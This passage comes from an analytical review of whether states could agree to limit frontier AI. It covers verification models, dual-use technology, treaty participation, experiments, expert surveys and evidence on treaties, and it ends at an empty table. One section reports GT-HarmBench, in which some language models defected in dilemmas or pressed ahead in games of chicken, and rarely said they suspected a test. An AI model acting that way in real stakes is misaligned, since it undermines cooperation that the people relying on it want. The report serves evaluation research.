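4. If the investment fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so if B is open to monitoring. B can then try again in the next period.

Coe and Vaynman concentrate on cases where B would arm without a deal, since otherwise there is nothing to negotiate. A then either tolerates the arming or responds with war or an arms race, and each of these is wasteful. B also keeps inspectors out because openness would help A in a conflict, and so would only bring B worse offers or an attack, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix. B is not trying to hide its arming, which A already expects.

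In a deal, B gives up arming and A makes it better offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the better offers end. When A relies on its own intelligence and sends no inspectors, such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V_B) − k

The symbols mean:

- δ is the weight that the states give to the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment succeeds in arming B.
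- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded.
- k is what the investment costs B.
- W is the value to B of being newly armed, which is what it could then get from a conflict.
- V_A and V_B are what A and B would get if the deal collapsed.
- S is the surplus that the deal creates. It equals 1/(1 − δ) − V_A − V_B, where 1/(1 − δ) is the present value of receiving 1 in every period.

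The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain by cheating for one period, and the left-hand side is the most it can expect to lose. B loses its reward if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then sees that it has armed, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. The reward cannot exceed S, because A would rather have no deal than offer more.

The transparency requirement is the lowest chance of detection at which cheating stops being worthwhile. It rises when B can arm faster or more reliably, since A has less time to catch B, and when new arms would bring B a larger advantage. Civilian look-alikes make any given chance of detection harder to reach. The terms in the inequality depend on one another, so changing one while holding the others fixed would be misleading. For instance, faster arming also affects what each side would get without a deal, which changes S.

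The choice between a limit and a total ban depends partly on how much a state could gain by cheating. An inspector can recognise a breach of a total ban more easily, but Coe and Vaynman note that a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limited to none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, a secret AI training run would bring a small advantage if rivals had systems nearly as good, but a much larger one if everyone else had stopped development.

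If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors. The deal must then satisfy much the same inequality, with the higher chance of detection that inspections bring. It must also satisfy another:

1 + δX + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V_B] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what A could get from a conflict by using what its inspectors had learned, such as the location of B's weak points. The 1 on the left is the current period's benefit, which the two states have already divided. The remaining terms on the left are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and openly starting to arm. If the left side is larger than the total value on the right, no division of the benefits can satisfy both states, and one of them will abandon the deal.

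More intrusive inspections raise X, so this condition, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, sets an upper limit on monitoring. A deal with inspectors is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter B from cheating and low enough to keep A from exploiting what it sees.

If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the two-state race, cheating that is certain to be caught in time only returns both states to racing without an agreement, which is worse for both. At C = 1, each state gets 0.275 from the mutual race, compared with 0.5 from keeping its promise. A deal can still hold when detection is somewhat less than certain, because a state that prefers the deal risks losing it by cheating.

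This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of monitoring as negligible compared with the cost of arming and war, whereas an AI agreement may cause serious delay. They also assume each period is so short that B can do little before A reacts. If a hidden project could make a decisive advance between two inspections, even perfect inspections would detect it too late.

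How much inspectors threaten security depends partly on what else they might see. Coe and Vaynman expect the greatest difficulty where the restricted activity is small, quick and possible at many sites, or takes place near other secrets. A large data centre is easy to find, but it may also hold a company's unreleased models, its customers' data and government work. An open society with privately owned facilities has less to lose from an inspection than a closed state whose army runs them. In the main model only one side can arm and be monitored, whereas in an AI agreement both could. The appendix shows that similar results hold in that case.

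A trusted third party can ease the tradeoff between transparency and security by carrying out the inspections and reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides must believe that the inspectors are impartial and include no spies. Better satellites and other ways of monitoring from outside can also help by making inspectors unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of the tradeoff in Iraq after the Gulf War, between the world wars and during the Cold War, three settings that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

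### Military and civilian uses

Most military technologies also have civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why states limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability makes violations harder to detect, and high integration means inspectors may learn more than the agreement requires.

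| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range rockets since 1970 | Limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Intrusive inspections of a narrow activity: nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. Only one of the five cases in the dead zone, modern biotechnology, had produced an arms control agreement. This was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology is also hard to classify by purpose, since the same plant can make fuel for reactors or for bombs. But states have accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear sites reveal little about the rest of their armed forces.

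The pattern fits the argument well, but it rests on only five cases, and states may fail to agree for other reasons. In some of the other cases, including early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe could not separate the effect of the technology from that of a lack of interest in arms control.

They place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Signs that a system is meant for military use may be hidden in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. AI is also likely to become part of so many weapons and commercial products that even limited access could expose other secrets. A civilian system can also be converted to military use very quickly, because the same model may find software flaws for a company to repair or for an army to exploit.

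This forecast goes beyond the cases Vaynman and Volpe tested. Their data leave out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI resembles these in many of its uses. They say that most of the excluded technologies would have been in the dead zone and that no international agreements limit them. But they acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting those technologies. The absence of a treaty on microprocessors is therefore weak evidence of what governments could do if they thought AI might cause a catastrophe.

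Where AI belongs also depends on what an agreement restricts. An agreement that banned AI for choosing military targets but allowed it for sorting parcels would belong in the dead zone. With a cap on the size of all training runs, inspectors would only have to establish how much compute a developer was using, without telling military from civilian work. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones. That ban would have hurt the civilian economy, and a cap on AI training would too, to a degree that depends on how much training it restricted.

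Such a cap would be more like a limit on warships. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and few companies can fill them with suitable chips. The activity inside is harder to interpret and more secret, so the scheme would predict an agreement that relied mainly on outside observation and carefully restricted inspections. But the same chips can train a model or run one, and developers can spread a training run over many sites. The more they spread it, the closer the cap comes to the dead zone. An agreement on algorithms or on copies of finished models would already be in the dead zone, since neither requires a conspicuous building.

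Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. For example, states could agree not to attack hospitals with AI-assisted cyber weapons without having to inspect each other's models. However, they could respond only after a violation had done its damage. Such an agreement could still deter attacks that a victim can survive and trace, but it would be of little use against loss of control, which may leave nobody able to respond.

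### Why many states stay outside

An agreement with perfect monitoring can still fail if too few states join it. Inspectors can catch a member that cheats, but they have no authority over a country that never signed.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analyses the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose there are ten states. Each state that acts to reduce a shared danger gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, but gives up 3.5 to do so. A state acting alone would lose 2.5, so no state acts without an agreement. If all ten act, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

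To work out who joins, economists often assume that the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider looks after itself. The FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, describes this approach for shared problems such as fisheries and climate change. In the example it gives these results:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
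| 3 | 0 (they do better not to act) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none left) |

Only the treaty with four members is stable. If one of them leaves, the other three stop acting, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 as a member. A larger treaty would shrink for the same reason. If it had ten members, one could raise its payoff from 6.5 to 9 by leaving, and others could then gain by leaving too, until four remained. The four-member treaty brings the world a total gain of 26, compared with 65 under full cooperation.

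In this version of the game, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of acting divided by the benefit. If acting cost 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, just two would join, although full cooperation would give every state 8.5. Participation therefore falls as the gains from full cooperation rise. Barrett finds that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation or 200 can be few enough. In both models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), treaties also achieve little when many countries share a resource.

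The outlook is better if two frontier states create all the danger. Restraint by either one might then bring every country a benefit of 5 and cost the restraining state 7, since each has a large industry to hold back. A state that acts alone would lose 2, but if both act, each gains 3. Neither can free ride, because if one leaves, the other would lose by continuing and so stops too. The agreement removes all the danger, whereas the four members in the ten-state example removed only 40% of it.

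The two frontier states may not agree to pause on their own. If restraint cost each of them 12, they would refuse, because each would gain only 10 from a joint pause. The other eight countries would gain 80 in total, so they could compensate both frontier states and still be much better off, but each of the eight would prefer the others to pay.

### When more states catch up

An outsider in Barrett's game only fails to help, but an outsider in an AI race might win or cause a catastrophe that harms everybody. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a stable pause, and adding equal states to the worked example supports this. The figures below hold the risk from racing at 15% and assume that a lone racer is nine times as likely to win as any one of the states that pause. If the others catch a cheater in time, they all race.

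| States in the race | C above which cheating never pays | Detection needed at C = 1 | Gain from a joint pause at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 37% | 0.225 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 54% | 0.200 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 61% | 0.180 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 60% | 0.165 |

With more competitors, each state has a smaller chance of winning if everyone pauses, so it gives up less by breaking the agreement. The joint pause is also worth less to each state, which leaves less to spend on verification even though there are more countries to monitor. Adding a third state raises the detection needed at C = 1 by 17 percentage points, and the next seven together add only about 6 more.

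A third state can destroy a two-state agreement by staying outside it. If the third state races while the other two pause, it wins 82% of the time. At C = 1, each pausing state then has a payoff of about −0.03, compared with 0.13 if both resume racing. Continuing the joint pause would be better for them only if C were above about 7.

But this also gives the third state a reason to join. It would get 0.57 by racing while the other two paused, 0.33 if all three paused, and 0.13 if all three raced. It therefore does better to sign if it believes the others would notice it racing and race too. The members can make their pause conditional on the third state's, but only if they can monitor a country that has not yet agreed to inspections.

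Aarne and Petrie point out that a state far enough ahead may prefer to race rather than join an agreement. In their model, if victory is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, a leader with an 80% chance of winning will join only if it puts the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race above about 17%. The weaker side could offer concessions to win it over. Otherwise the leader may become willing to join only as its lead shrinks, and by then other states may also be catching up. A two-state agreement is therefore easiest to reach when the second state is close enough to worry the first and the third is still far behind.

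## Laboratory experiments and surveys

The game models assume that governments work out their interests and act on them. Experimenters can test part of this assumption by paying volunteers to play similar games. Surveys help with another gap in the models by measuring how dangerous people think AI is.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

Many of the experiments build on a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008 to model the climate problem. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they faced a known risk of losing all that money.

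When that risk was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one in ten when it was 50% and none when it was 10%. It makes sense that groups failed at 10%, because a fair share of the target costs €20, while a player who pays nothing keeps an average of €36 even if the group fails. At 90%, that player keeps an average of only €4, yet half the groups still fell short.

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players know the danger point only roughly. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten, and each group played one round for real money. A student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten members €0.05. If the group bought too few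 chips, each member lost €15.

Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range, within which every number was equally likely. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avert the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
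| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of averting the loss. In the bottom three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, about 7%. Cooperation therefore broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20.

### Why the exact danger point matters

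Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and each player buys 15. Each pays €6, receives €7.50 from the group's chips and finishes with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody buys any. A player who buys one chip fewer saves €0.95 (the chip's €1 price minus its €0.05 return) but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody gains by cheating if the others pay their share. Everyone buying nothing is also stable, because no player can reach 150 alone. Because both outcomes are stable, this is a trust game.

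The trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each extra chip in that range lowers the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, but an expensive chip costs the buyer a net €0.95. A selfish player will therefore buy no expensive chips, even if everyone else does. But the ten players together gain €1.50 from the lower risk and €0.50 in payments for each €1 chip. If they all bought their full 20 chips, they would finish with €30 each.

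An expensive chip is worth buying for its own sake only if

loss ÷ width of the range ≥ €0.95

With a loss of €15, the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. The range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but the range from 140 to 160 is too wide, and cooperation broke down there in the experiment.

Cooperation can withstand more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, full cooperation would have been stable even for the range from 100 to 200. This limits what we can infer from students playing for small sums. Governments that feared human extinction might keep cooperating under uncertainty that led the students to stop, although restraint would also require them to give up far more than the students did.

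In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not undermine cooperation as long as players knew the danger point. This suggests that governments could cooperate on AI without knowing exactly how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they knew how far developers could safely go.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds while a negotiation is under way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, using a version of Milinski's game in which players could make proposals and pledges. Each of the four versions below had ten groups of six. In the last two, players unexpectedly learned the narrower range after five of the ten rounds.

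| What players knew about the target | Groups that raised $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 exactly | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| Between $0 and $240, then between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| Between $0 and $240, then between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. But with so few groups, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

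Hurlstone and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which groups with an uncertain danger point still cooperated more than groups with no danger point. In one experiment, letting players announce their intentions greatly improved the chance of success, because richer players could signal that they would make up for what poorer players had been unable to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* likewise reports that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups. It had no effect on committed free riders, but it made cooperative players more willing to persist after their group had fallen behind. This result is less encouraging for an AI race between two states, because a single committed free rider would make up half the group.

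### How well anyone knows the danger point for AI

Participants in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment kept cooperating when the uncertainty about the danger point was about 3% on either side, but not when it was 7%. Nobody can say nearly that precisely how capable an AI system has to be before people could lose control of it.

Forecasts by AI researchers give some idea of how uncertain the pace of AI progress is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, though the two milestones are nearly the same.

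The researchers' answers also depended on the form of the question. Those asked for the year by which they expected a 50% chance of human-level performance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. These forecasts predate three years of rapid progress, so the dates are of little use now, but a gap of nearly two decades between wordings shows how little the researchers knew. AI may also become dangerous before it reaches human-level performance, or stay controllable after it does.

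Better tests of AI systems could narrow the range of possible danger points, but the experiments suggest that a modest improvement would achieve little. Governments could instead set a precise limit, such as a cap on training compute. This would make clear what counts as cheating, but countries could still gain by cheating. The groups with uncertain danger points also set targets, and many of their members then bought less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threat of disaster is too uncertain to deter cheating, countries need to add a penalty of their own, such as trade restrictions.

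### What experts expect

Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

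Using the mean answer instead of the median can change which game governments are in. In the worked example of a two-state race, governments that put the cost of catastrophe, C, at 5 need only reassurance if racing brings a 15% risk, which is close to the mean, but they need enforcement if the risk is 5%, the median.

Critics dispute whether such answers mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions, and reports the view that preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Answers also depend heavily on who takes part. The median answer to a similar question was about 50% among the audience of a public event at Harvard, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be more worried than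 most.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Geopolitics, the category that included international competition and conflict, was named by 0.2%.

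These answers are consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. But they matter for coordination, because researchers who mostly worry about how people use AI may give their governments little encouragement to limit how companies develop it.

In the most recent large survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts directly about competition. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

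| Risk | If practices continue as they are | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts thought that mitigation could cut this risk by more than half. However, Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. One expert may have imagined a treaty and another better domestic testing, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of an international agreement.

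The figures are also not comparable with estimates of extinction risk. A single cyberattack could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

### Public support for waiting

Polls in the United States show considerable support for caution. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the figure.

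A person can agree with that statement and still oppose a pause that China does not join. The statement does not mention China, the delay to useful products or the inspections an agreement would require, so it measures support for the goal better than support for any particular treaty. American polls also cannot show whether people in China would accept a pause, or how much their views would influence their government.

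Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. If officials differ in the same way, they may disagree about how urgent an agreement is even when they have the same fears.

### Volunteers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online volunteers played companies competing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who advanced furthest won a prize. But the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the greater their risk of losing everything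 they had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk to help predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

Players also tended to copy their rivals. If the race was level and a player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of switching to unsafe development by about 80%. Players who were behind also seemed more inclined to take risks, but this effect was weaker. It depended on what the player had done in the previous round, and when both players had just chosen safe development, it was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses.

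The copying is what we would expect in a trust game, even though unsafe play was the better choice in any single round. It suggests that letting players see their rivals' choices could encourage recklessness as well as restraint. The evidence is tentative because Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. An accident in their game harmed only the player who caused it, so the results cannot show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make rivals more careful.

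### Language models in the same dilemmas

Researchers can also give these choices to AI systems, which can play thousands of games cheaply. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In one scenario, the defence minister of a medium-sized state must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development.

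In most of the tests, each model played against a copy of itself. The pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time overall, 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in trust games, so even when mutual restraint was stable, the models often failed to achieve it. Results varied widely between models. In prisoner's dilemmas, the rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

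Presentation also made a large difference. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time. An official asking a model for advice on an AI race could therefore get a different answer by describing the race as a table of payoffs instead of a story about weapons.

Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models that various institutions were available to help. A trusted mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. Contracts did harm in games of chicken, where both sides do worst if neither gives way. Many models pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which neither did rose from 6% to 38%.

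The models rarely wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, so such suspicions probably did not drive the results. But a language model has no voters, army or territory to lose, so its choices are poor evidence of what a government would do. The mediator was also just a few sentences added to the prompt, with an instruction to both sides to trust it. The United States and China would first have to find a mediator they both trusted.

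## Statistical studies of treaties

Students and language models are poor substitutes for governments, so researchers have also measured what governments did after signing real treaties. The results are mostly discouraging, but they are hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to sign.

### The 2022 review

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led the largest synthesis of this research, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. His team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, as he recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

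Those studies measured outcomes as different as trade, emissions and torture, so the team needed a common scale. In *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) planned to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which would have shown how large the effect was compared with ordinary variation. The team instead converted the results to Z-statistics, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

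A Z-statistic is usually an estimate divided by its standard error. A treaty estimated to cut emissions by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, has a Z-statistic of 4, while one estimated to cut them by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, has a Z-statistic of only 2. A high Z-statistic is therefore strong evidence of an effect, but the effect may be small.

The pooled studies covered 53 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties in each group had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies.

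| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

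Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two environmental treaties, which may differ from the other 31 in many ways. Poirier also told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement.

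Monitoring might still help in an AI agreement, despite the finding on transparency. Many of the treaties concern how a government treats its own people. If inspectors expose torture in one country, its neighbours do not respond by torturing their own citizens, so exposure does the government little harm. In an AI race, exposure could hurt a cheater far more, because its rival can resume racing.

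The team also found larger effects in studies that measured change from the signing of a treaty than in those that measured it from ratification, and no effect in those that started when the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than legal obligation does. *Before ratification* offers another explanation: a state may change its policies early to win support for ratification in its partner country, so studies that start at ratification miss part of the effect. Governments may also sign after they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty caused little of the change.

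### Estimating the effect of the tobacco convention

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, shows why a treaty's effects are hard to estimate. It promotes measures such as tobacco taxes and advertising bans, and 181 countries had joined by 2019. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so researchers who simply compared the years before and after 2003 would credit the treaty with a decline that had already begun. They also could not easily compare members with non-members, because nearly every country had joined.

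*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) uses two methods to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, based on data from 71 countries between 1970 and 2015.

In an interrupted time series analysis, they tested whether the trend in yearly changes in consumption per adult jumped or bent after 2003. The estimated jump was 24 cigarettes in the wrong direction, toward a slower decline. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −1 to 49, so the jump could have been due to chance.

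They also built a forecasting model from data on each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. They fitted it to the years before 2003 and compared its forecasts with later consumption. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast, but the difference would have had to exceed 364 to fall outside the 95% prediction interval.

Neither method gave any sign that the treaty had sped up the global decline. Results were similar when Hoffman and colleagues measured the treaty's effect from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year each country ratified it.

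The global figure combines opposite results in richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The interrupted time series confirmed a faster decline in Europe but not in high-income countries as a group. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing there as rules tightened elsewhere. If companies did move their marketing, the treaty shifted some of the harm instead of preventing it. An AI agreement might do the same if developers moved to countries with weaker rules.

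Both methods assume that earlier patterns would have continued without the treaty. If smoking was about to rise for some other reason, they would miss a benefit of the treaty. They also test the treaty and not the policies it promotes, which do reduce smoking where governments carry them out fully. Supporters point to benefits that might not show up in cigarette consumption for years. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, for example, describes how the convention helped Uruguay defend its tobacco rules before a legal tribunal.

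### Why good compliance can mislead

Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a new weapon and sign a treaty banning it. The other 20 don't sign, and ten of them build the weapon. Half of the non-members now have the weapon and every member complies with the ban. But the treaty has changed nothing, because its members would not have built the weapon anyway.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with their treaties simply because the treaties require little. The more an agreement requires of a state, the more the state can gain by cheating and the larger the penalty needed to deter it. The paper was a reply to legal scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaties although they are rarely punished for breaking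 them, and inferred that enforcement matters little.

For example, suppose each unit of restraint by one of two states lowers its own payoff by 2 and gives both states a benefit of 1.5. If both comply with an agreement of x units, each gains x. A state that cheats while the other complies gains a further 0.5x. If the largest available penalty is 1, the deepest agreement they can sustain is two units. Both will comply, and nobody will need to impose the penalty. An agreement of ten units would bring each state five times as much, but it would fail without a penalty of at least 5. Observers who saw only the perfect compliance could wrongly conclude that the two states did not need stronger enforcement.

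Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, gives another reason to expect shallow treaties. States are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, so they negotiate cautiously and often agree on little more than the status quo.

Scholars who stress capacity and norms answer that many violations are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or officials to carry it out, or a change may take time. In such cases, clearer rules and practical help would do more good than penalties. The tobacco results are consistent with this, since Hoffman and colleagues name weak government capacity as one likely reason for the poor results in low- and middle-income countries. A shallow agreement can also change what governments expect of one another and lead to a deeper one, as when states added the Montreal Protocol to an ozone convention that had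 no binding limits.

Which side is right probably depends on what an AI agreement requires and which governments it binds. The United States and China have ample resources to supervise their few frontier developers. If either broke a limit on training runs, the reason would more likely be temptation than a shortage of inspectors. Lack of capacity matters more for an agreement that requires 100 governments to each prevent criminals from misusing AI.

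### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits its non-nuclear members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Researchers have tried harder for the NPT than for most treaties to separate the treaty's effect from states' choice to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a count of 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

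Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who made that count, published their own study in 2016. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to ratify, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of doing so in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about 83% lower.

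The method works only if the matched countries were equally interested in nuclear weapons. Governments have good reason to hide that interest, so countries that look alike in the data may have had different intentions. Researchers also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few cases that recoding one or two can change a result. CSIS therefore thinks it may be impossible to establish the treaty's causal effect from statistics. But it notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of Fuhrmann and Lupu's result.

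The treaty may also have influenced countries that never joined, for example by reassuring them that their neighbours would not build a bomb. In that case, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect.

The 2022 review found no measurable effect for security treaties as a group, but an average can hide the effect of a single treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result indicates that the NPT, one of the most important security treaties, may have prevented several weapons programmes. The review counted none of its security treaties as having enforcement mechanisms, but powerful states can enforce treaties themselves. CSIS mentions sanctions and the threat or use of force among the ways they have been willing to uphold the NPT, and a count of enforcement clauses would miss such pressure.

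### How treaties end

A treaty's exit terms affect both how many states join and how long restraint lasts. The right to leave makes joining less risky, especially when nobody knows how a technology will develop. But each member must then plan for the others' departure.

Finke (2026) surveys arms and environmental agreements in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. None of them specifies a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved and end the agreement for all parties. Most of their terms concern a state that wants to leave early.

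| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
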